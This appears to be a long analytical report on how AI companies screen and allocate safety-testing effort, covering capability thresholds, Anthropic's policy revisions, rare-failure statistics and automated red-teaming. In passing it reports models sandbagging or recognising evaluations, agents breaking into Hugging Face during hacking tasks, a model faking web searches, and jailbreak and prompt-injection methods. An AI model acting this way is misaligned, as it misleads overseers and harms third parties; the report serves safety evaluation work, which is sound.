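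4. If the model has reached the level, OpenAI has to put matching safeguards in place.

The group considers both the scores and how trustworthy the tests are when it makes its decision. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to check the automated tests. Without these deep dives, a faulty test could keep clearing dangerous models, because nobody would look closely at a model that had passed.

Until February 2026, Anthropic used a different kind of screen, which compared each new model with the last one to get a full assessment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff ran another full assessment if the new model was at least four times ahead in "effective compute", or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a fourfold gain equals the improvement from quadrupling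 the computing power used in training.

Comparing each model with the last fully tested one, instead of the last release, stops small steps from adding up unnoticed. If every release were 1.6 times ahead of the one before, the third release after a fully tested model would be 4.1 times ahead of that model and would need full tests.

Anthropic also had a shortcut for AI research. One of its thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which is hard to test. A model that can't do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks presumably can't do that job either, so Anthropic treated failure on those tasks as sufficient evidence that a model was below the threshold.

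Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and pairs them with early-warning tests. It sets the alert score low enough that a model should reach it before reaching the level itself. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert score for a hacking capability but stayed below the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

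### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each category it tracks. A model at High makes existing dangers significantly worse, while one at Critical creates a new kind of danger.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices make known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
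| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Does research at a superhuman level, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

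Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity must have safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified standards strong enough for that level.

A model that reaches High still needs capability evaluations, because testers have to check whether it has reached Critical. A trial with novices doesn't help much with that, since the Critical threshold in biology depends partly on what an expert could do with the model's help. The tests get harder as models improve, and fewer people are qualified to run them. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, one for amateurs and one for well-resourced teams, create a similar problem.

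### What the screen saves

Suppose a company makes ten releases, and that screening a model takes 1 unit of testing effort while a full evaluation takes 20. Fully evaluating every release without screening would take 200 units.

| Releases that trip the screen | Cost of screening | Cost of full evaluations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 9 | 10 | 180 | 190 |
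| 10 | 10 | 200 | 210 |

If three screens are tripped, the company saves 130 units of effort, which it could use to investigate a danger that nobody has a test for yet. A screen takes a twentieth as much effort as a full evaluation, so it saves effort overall as long as it clears more than one model in 20.

But a screen can also save effort by missing dangerous models. Suppose three of the ten models are dangerous and the screen has a 70% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all three is 34%. If the team lowers the cut-off so that the chance for each is 95%, the chance of catching all three rises to 86%. The lower cut-off might also flag two harmless models, which would raise the total effort to as much as 110 units. The extra 40 units seem worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic.

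A model could also deliberately do badly on the screening test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise when somebody is evaluating them. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help much if the model can deliberately score below it.

### When every model trips the screen

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them or rule anything out. In the example, a saturated screen trips for all ten releases, so the company spends 210 units, 10 more than it would without a screen.

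According to OpenAI, its Astra model scored 100% in the summer of 2026 on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software. The benchmark could therefore no longer measure improvement. OpenAI also worried that material about those flaws might have got into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

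The Critical level requires a model to find unknown flaws, so even a perfect, uncontaminated score on known flaws couldn't have shown that Astra had reached it. OpenAI therefore had experts test Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer when somebody opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI based its decision on all this evidence.

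A harder screen can restore some of the saving. If it takes 4 units per model and flags three models in ten, the total is 100 units. But good hacking tests are expensive to build, and the new screen may not stay useful for long. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95%, developers may be training on the benchmark.

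### Acting without proof

A team that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can treat it as if it has. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to apply stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. The policy acknowledged that Anthropic might, for a long period, be unable either to show that a model was close to a threshold or to rule it out.

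That situation arose eight days after the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a package of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model had done so. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

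OpenAI did something similar with Astra at the next level, Critical. In August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, it began strengthening security controls and testing safeguards more heavily. If it had waited to confirm this, it would have kept developing a Critical model with weaker protections for more than three weeks.

When a company treats a model as over the threshold as a precaution, it shifts effort from measuring the danger to testing the safeguards, which can raise or lower the total. Suppose the three models that tripped the screen are either all over the threshold or all under it. Testing the safeguards takes 15 units of effort for the first model and 5 for each of the others, since developers can reuse much of the work. Any model that is over the threshold, or treated as over it, also needs a 20-unit check that it hasn't reached the next level.

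| Approach | Total if the models are over the threshold | Total if they are under it |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation first | 155 | 70 |
| Assume they are over it | 95 | 95 |

Precaution saves 60 units if the models are over the threshold and wastes 25 if they aren't. On these invented figures, it uses fewer units on average whenever the chance that they are over the threshold is more than about 29%. The figures leave out the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, which strengthens the case for precaution.

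The saving can carry over to later releases. OpenAI applies its framework to models that might reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". Once it has a good report for the High threshold in biology, it has less reason to check whether each new model reaches that threshold.

But if the assumption is wrong, safeguards may block users' harmless questions unnecessarily. The team also learns less about what the model can do, which matters if a safeguard fails. When Anthropic discovered that its biology classifiers had been off on its contractor platforms for 11 months, how serious the lapse was depended partly on how much help the models could have given without them. A company that had stopped measuring this would find it harder to judge the seriousness of such a lapse.

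### How Anthropic gave up its preset triggers

Anthropic has rewritten its testing rules several times, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Dropped tests specified in advance; allowed up to six months of improvements between full assessments, up from three |
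| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold for state programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security had to withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the preset triggers for full assessments; introduced risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews |
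| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again |

Anthropic slowed its testing schedule in 2024 partly because it found that testing every three months left teams too little time to make evaluations more thorough or improve their methods. At 20 units each, four full evaluations a year use 80 units and two use 40, so the slower schedule would free half the budget for better tests.

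In 2024, Anthropic also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because preset tests could miss new risks or flag them too early. Its best tests also changed too often for board approval beforehand to be practical. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy kept fixed rules for when to run a full assessment, but required staff to argue from the evidence they thought best.

Version 3.0 also removed the fixed rules for timing and stopped listing the safeguards that more capable future models would need. Instead, Anthropic uses its risk reports to argue how large each risk is and whether the benefits justify it. The argument about misalignment in the August 2026 report rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Under the old policy, a fourfold gain required a full assessment. Staff can now prioritise tests of whichever claim has the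 weakest support, but no rule requires them to.

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because of a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company therefore separated what it would do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also said it couldn't yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

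GovAI, a research organisation, reports another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious weakness of any system that ties safeguards to thresholds, because the people deciding whether a model is dangerous work for the company that would have to pay for the safeguards or accept the pause.

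GovAI's reviewers at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They came to view it more positively, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors went ahead without similar ones. The reviewers thought it better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new reports, especially for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They were also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

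Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it had broken a promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a strong argument and decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He also complains that the policy requires nothing before a release. But he accepts that staff can write more honestly when a report can't block anything.

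Both assessments seem right about different parts of the change. The old rules let outsiders check, for example, whether Anthropic ran a full assessment after a fourfold gain. They were much less useful for deciding whether a model was dangerous, which was already open to argument under version 2. Anthropic could have kept a fixed rule for when to test and still used risk reports to argue about the results.

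### A threshold that no screen can measure

Anthropic has moved far from cheap screening tests, as its threshold for automated research shows. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. In version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

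Doubling the speed of progress means fitting two years of gains into one, and those gains multiply. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double speed has to bring an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic also decided in July that AI doesn't cross the threshold by making up for a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, but AI tools keep it at its old speed. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, but the threshold isn't met. Anthropic reasons that this trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That's sensible, but outsiders will reasonably be suspicious when a company narrows a definition as its models get closer to meeting it.

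If Anthropic was trying to avoid the threshold, it didn't do so for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing from 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said Anthropic didn't think that model had met it, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts acceleration Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

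The announcement gives some support to the argument about incentives. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required at least enough security to stop states from stealing it. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to less demanding steps, such as ambitious security research and keeping logs of all critical AI development. Anthropic was probably more willing to announce that it had crossed the threshold because doing so required less of it. That makes the announcement more believable but less useful as protection.

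METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Other outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

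Mowshowitz wanted another threshold between what Claude Opus 4.6 could do and the start of runaway progress. Anthropic concedes in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Version 2.2 of the policy had one, based on the work of an entry-level researcher. A replacement would give testers something to measure before the company's whole research programme speeds up.

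### Testing before release may be too late

How early a team needs to test depends on the threat model. Someone who wants help with a weapon can't use a model that only the developer's staff can reach, so testing for that danger shortly before release is early enough unless somebody steals the model. But a model that might hack other systems without being told to can do damage as soon as it can run code and reach a network, even before release.

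Hobbhahn argues that release is no longer the important barrier, and the Hugging Face breach is good evidence for this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on the ExploitGym hacking tasks. A developer that measures hacking ability before adding safeguards can therefore cause the harm it is testing for. But the argument goes too far for biological weapons, because releasing a model still gives far more people the chance to misuse it.

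The two companies now act at several stages.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Safeguards at Critical; monitoring of tool use for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | No fixed capability trigger since version 3.0 |
| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use of models at High in cybersecurity | Published analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model poses significantly greater risks |
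| Release | Safeguards against misuse at High in biology or cybersecurity | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |

Under version 2.2, if a model in training matched the capabilities of one that needed stronger security, Anthropic had to pause training until that security was in place.

Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models requires it to explain a model's risks within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed in public. The rule was already in version 3.0 and remains in version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026. It covers misalignment and automated research but not weapons. If staff started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic reached that decision on 20 March, the analysis would be due by 19 April, 49 days after the first use.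 The rule doesn't require Anthropic to test the model before staff use it or to stop using it in the meantime.

The policy has a separate 30-day limit for risk reports. Since July, a report may describe the company's position as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made that change so that staff wouldn't have to add last-minute developments.

OpenAI's response to Astra extended to training. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The framework's instruction to halt development at Critical arguably didn't apply yet, because OpenAI confirmed the level only on 1 September. By then, it thought its safeguards were good enough for release. The date when a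 company officially confirms a capability level can therefore affect whether it has to halt development.

OpenAI has since proposed a more demanding rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework for it.

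Testing earlier also takes more resources. If the company in the example screened five snapshots of each model instead of one, screening would take 50 units instead of 10. With one full evaluation for each of three models, the total would be 110, still well below 200. But if the screen were saturated and every snapshot got a full evaluation, the total would be 1,050. Continuous monitoring can reduce the need for such frequent testing, but OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

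## How should a fixed number of hours be split?

A team that has ranked its risks, or screened a model against its thresholds, still has to decide how many hours to spend on each risk. Spending them all on the top risk is usually a mistake, because testing has diminishing returns. The first day on a new kind of attack may turn up five serious problems, and the tenth day none. The next hour should go to the risk where it would be most useful, which may be some way down the ranking.

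A simple model shows how this works. Let the value of what testers find in a category after t hours be:

V(1 − e^(−rt))

V is the value of everything there is to find, and r is the speed at which testers find it. V depends on expected harm and on whether anyone can fix a problem once they know about it. Category A has V = 10 and r = 0.02, while category B has V = 6 and r = 0.1. Testers need about 35 hours to find half the value in A, but only about 7 in B.

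| Hours on A | Hours on B | Value found in A | Value found in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 8.6 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 74 | 26 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The best split of 100 hours is about 74 to A and 26 to B. Spending all 100 on A, the more valuable category, loses about a third of the total value that the best split would produce.

The best split gives each hour to the category where it adds the most, and one more hour adds roughly Vre^(−rt). At the start, that is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so B gets the first hour. After about 11 hours on B, another hour there also adds only 0.2. From then on the team works on both, and A gets five-sixths of the remaining time because B's returns fall five times as fast.

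A team with 11 hours or fewer should therefore spend them all on B, which is quicker to find, even though A is more severe. Eleven hours would yield 4.0 from B but only 2.0 from A.

This has a limit. Testers work through B five times as fast as A, so A gets the first hour if A is worth more than five times as much as B. If A included a possible pandemic and was worth 1,000, it would take the first 175 hours, and a team with 100 hours would never reach B.

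Nobody knows V or r exactly, but with 100 hours, errors in estimating them matter fairly little. If A were worth 20 instead of 10, only about six hours should move from B to A, and a team that kept the old split would lose less than 1% of the value. With ten hours, a wrong estimate can determine whether a category gets tested at all.

### Slow starts

In the allocation model, the first hour is the most productive, which isn't always true in practice. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, an early account of its work with biosecurity specialists, estimates that experts need to spend 100 hours or more with an AI model to understand its abilities in one field. They spend some of that time learning how to talk to the AI model or get round its refusals. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours on biology.

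If A needed 40 hours of preparation before testers found anything, a team with less than about 62 hours would do better to spend them all on B. Splitting 50 hours evenly would be particularly wasteful, because A's 25 hours would all go on preparation. This is a reason to test some fields thoroughly on alternate releases instead of briefly on every release, provided testing them can safely wait.

Developers can also make testers faster. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave testers details of its safeguards, so they could focus on the most valuable areas, and showed them the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. Anthropic also found that long collaborations uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations. In the model, help that made testers 50% faster on A would help as much as adding 35 hours to the original 100.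 An outside evaluator with ten days of access may find it easier to get a good briefing than another week.

### Tests that cannot change a decision

V should count only findings that somebody would act on. The value of information is how much a test result improves a decision. If a team would do the same thing whatever the result, the test is worth nothing for that decision, however serious the risk.

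Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a safeguard that fully prevents a $100 million loss. A test detects the danger 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm.

| Chance of the danger before testing | Decision without a test | Chance after a clean result | Decision after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No safeguard | 1% | No safeguard | $3.6 million |
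| 50% | Add the safeguard | 17% | Add the safeguard | $0 |

In the first case, the test is valuable because an alarm would make the developer add a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped. In the second, the danger is ten times as likely, but the test is worthless because the safeguard is worth its $10 million cost whatever the result. Even a clean result leaves a 17% chance of losing $100 million. A test that caught the danger 95% of the time would be worth about $2.8 million, because a clean result would lower the chance to about 5% and the developer could save the $10 million.

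Anthropic reasoned this way when it stopped running uplift trials on models that would get its stronger safeguards anyway. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed and abandoned safety goals, gives two more examples of moving effort to where it does more good. In May 2026 Anthropic delayed the first phase of an experimental security project by four and a half months because it expected a greater safety benefit from more ordinary security improvements. By October it had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and a recent repeat found nothing either.

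It is sensible to drop a check that only duplicates another. But two clean results are weaker evidence if the problem being tested for is rare, and Anthropic didn't publish the size of either sample. A test may also inform several decisions. For example, a trial that can't change this model's safeguards might still show how serious it would be if they failed, as they did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

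### What a clean result rules out

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for interpreting a test with no failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a model handling a million similar requests a day would fail about 10,000 times a day.

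The rule follows from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)^n if each trial fails with probability p. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Halving the upper limit always means doubling the total number of trials. A team that has reached 1% with 300 trials needs 600 in total to reach 0.5% and 30,000 to reach 0.01%. Repetition is therefore a good way to measure common failures but a very slow way to rule out rare ones.

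The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred slight variations on one prompt may show little more than a handful of different prompts would. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately, so a determined one may succeed even when the average failure rate is low.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Testers can get more from a small sample by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this at Anthropic. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to get instructions from a model. They estimated each prompt's probability of getting a harmful answer, however small. They could often calculate this from the probabilities the model gave to each word, without waiting for the model to produce a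 harmful answer.

They then used the ten most dangerous prompts in a small sample to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger one. If the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 1,000, the exponent has halved, from −6 to −3. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about 3% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. A team could forecast this after 1,000 prompts, without having seen a harmful answer.

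When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on a cheap model that could write many attacks or a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per attack. Using the forecasts, they picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was right more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The improvement was modest overall, but larger when the wrong choice would have made the most difference.

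These forecasts assume that later prompts will be like the earlier ones. A team can use them to see that more of the same attack will eventually work, but not to predict what happens when somebody invents a new one.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tries to measure rare failures more directly. It uses importance sampling, which makes a failure more common and then corrects the estimate for the increase. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. If that version gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and each such answer is 200 times as likely as it would be from the original, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of that order with 500 samples, far fewer than ordinary sampling would need. But testers need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely get.

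*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by estimating the probability of a rare failure in stages. For example, the method finds the prompts that produce the longest tenth of answers, then searches near those prompts for the longest tenth again. Four such stages reach a one-in-10,000 event, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce runaway answers. The paper also notes that automated red-teaming finds where a model fails but doesn't measure how probable failure is, because it deliberately seeks out bad prompts. The paper's own probabilities apply to artificial prompts, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting failures in use.

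Many dangerous behaviours have no intermediate stages for testers to follow, unlike answer length, which can increase gradually. As Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench*, an agent either tries to hack a website or it doesn't. They compared ways of producing realistic examples of rare behaviours, using a very small model and a billion labelled responses, and found none that produced representative examples with little compute. Special prompts and changes to the model's internal activity took little compute, but their examples weren't representative. Training the model on real examples caught up only after about a million runs. A team working from the unrepresentative examples could fix a version of the problem that users would hardly ever meet.

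### Letting early results choose the next test

Instead of fixing its split in advance, a team can start testing, see where failures appear, and move its effort there. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this idea on 824 recorded trials of an AI agent handling 70 airline scenarios, such as cancelling a booking. They scored each scenario's impact from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action).

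Their method is a version of Thompson sampling. For each scenario, the program keeps a range of plausible failure rates, draws one at random, and multiplies it by the scenario's impact score. It runs the scenario with the highest result, then updates that scenario's range. Suppose an irreversible action with an impact score of 5 has passed all four of its trials. If all failure rates were considered equally plausible at the start, its average estimated failure rate is now one in six, which gives a score of 5 × 1/6 = 0.83. A lookup with an impact score of 1 that has failed three of four trials has an average rate of two in three and a score of 0.67. The irreversible action has the higher average score, but either can be selected because the draws are random.

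The fullest version also uses details known beforehand, such as whether a scenario involves a payment. This table shows how much of the greatest possible impact-weighted total of failures each approach found:

| How the program chose | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trials for every scenario | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Mostly the highest impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
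| Thompson sampling with scenario details | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, the adaptive method found about three and a half times as much as an even split. It used 2.8% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34% for the even split. Most of the gain came from multiplying impact by observed failures, which a team could do in a spreadsheet.

The result probably doesn't carry over to catastrophic risks. About two-fifths of the recorded trials were failures, so the program had plenty of failures to learn from. If a failure happens once in 10,000 trials, 50 trials will almost certainly produce none, and the program will have to rely on only the impact scores and its starting assumptions.

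The scoring also counts the same failure every time it happens, so a program can do well by rerunning a scenario that has already failed. A red team usually gains little from seeing the same bug for the tenth time. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury accept that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. They also warn against assuming that a scenario is safe because the program gave it few trials.

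A team could reduce both problems by setting aside, say, a fifth of its hours for areas where it has found no failures so far, and by counting only the first few examples of each kind of failure.

### What machines can cover

Automated auditing tools can take over much of the search for ordinary failures. Anthropic's AI investigator, with its thousands of simulated sessions, works from scenarios that people wrote. OpenAI has tried starting from real conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

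1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use AI graders to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, measure the same things in real use and compare.

The simulation can help a team decide where its people should look. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For banned content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The audit would also have revealed, before GPT-5.1's release, that the model had begun using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

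The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted this calculator trick in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better on behaviours that had changed substantially, which a team most needs to know about.

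The method's simulated conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests than traditional ones are, an advantage that is hard to get by adding human hours. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from each type of traditional test, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A model is less likely to behave better than usual during a test it can't recognise.

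But sampling ordinary conversations can miss rare failures, as the rule of three implies. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Simulation also can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. It is best for finding common problems with little effort, which leaves experts more time for rare and new ones.

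In the two-category model, if machines found everything in B without using any expert hours, the experts could spend all 100 hours on A. The total would rise from 13.3 to 14.6, even though the experts worked no faster.

### Anthropic's automated attacker against its bug bounties

Teams can also automate some of the attacks. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined abilities of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but it declared the goal complete on 6 October.

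Anthropic based this on the comparison with bug bounties against its biology classifiers. The automated system took a day or two, and it beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier generation and tied in the other.

This is strong evidence that a machine can do this particular job. Comparing it with the best person in each pairing, instead of the average, was a demanding test, and Anthropic had used the classifiers in its products. Speed also matters, because a team can repeat a two-day attack after every change to a classifier but can't run a bounty that often.

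The 24 pairings are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Even if they were independent, 24 pairings without a loss would be consistent with a system that loses about 12% of the time. They involved only eight questions, and with eight independent pairings that figure would rise to about 31%. All 24 concerned one kind of weapon and one company's defences.

Anthropic also judged its own contest. It has promised a longer account, but its October announcement didn't explain how it scored the attacks, how much computing the system used, or whether the system had learned from earlier human submissions. If it had, then bounties helped produce the system that outperformed them, and ending them could make later versions worse. People can also contribute ideas from outside the system's training. Anthropic still lists bug bounties as a protection in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which seems wise.

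A company could reasonably use the automated attacker for routine checks and save its bounty money for new questions, new products and attacks that the machine didn't find. A useful next experiment would be to show people the machine's results and pay them only for attacks that differ from those.

### What still needs experts

The automated attacker started with eight questions already chosen and had classifiers to work against, but much red-teaming has neither. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper by Microsoft's red team, draws eight lessons from testing more than 100 of the company's own products. It treats red-teaming as emulating real attacks on complete systems, which goes beyond benchmarking the model alone. The team starts from a threat model, then uses case studies to show how it applies to a wide range of security and safety risks.

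Red-teaming a complete system is harder to automate. Suppose a company connects a model to employees' email, calendars and files. Someone who knows the product and its users has to work out who might attack the system, what they would want, and whether they could get it by sending a meeting invitation with hidden instructions. Once that person has described the attack, a machine can try thousands of versions.

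OpenAI's experience supports this. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of GPT-4o's voice feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice unprompted. A team can't automate a search for a behaviour nobody has thought of. Other testers got past DALL-E's ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", meaning requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. People found both problems, and their findings could then be turned into automated tests.

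Experts also have to judge answers that a grader can't. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could write biological experiment protocols, and it looks for people who know about law, medicine or the politics of a particular region. Local knowledge helps because a phrase that seems harmless to a grader trained mostly on English may be a threat in another country. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, describes an alliance that brings universities, researchers and regional experts into Microsoft's testing.

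This kind of judgement can become the bottleneck as automation improves. If a machine finds 500 possible biological jailbreaks overnight and a virologist needs 12 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 100 hours. A team with a 100-hour budget would have no expert time left for anything else. It would do better to group similar results, have the virologist check a few from each group, and spend the remaining hours on questions the machine was never given.

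## What do system cards show about where the effort went?

AI companies don't publish how they split their testing hours, so outsiders have to infer it from system cards. Three documents from autumn 2026 suit comparison because they came out within weeks of each other. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

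### Counting the tests

In the table below, a test is any question set, simulation or exercise with its own heading and its own data. Anthropic's automated behaviour audit therefore counts as one test, although it produces several dozen scores, and a second analysis of the same transcripts doesn't count as another. Page counts run from the start of one section to the start of the next.

The rows for Google DeepMind give only pages because its headings mark the stages of an assessment, such as threat modelling and elicitation. The rows for OpenAI give only tests because it publishes its card as a web page. The OpenAI rows leave out biology, which the company's framework also requires it to test.

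"Everyday harms" includes self-harm, child safety and bias. "Alignment" covers evaluations of whether a model deceives people, breaks rules or evades control.

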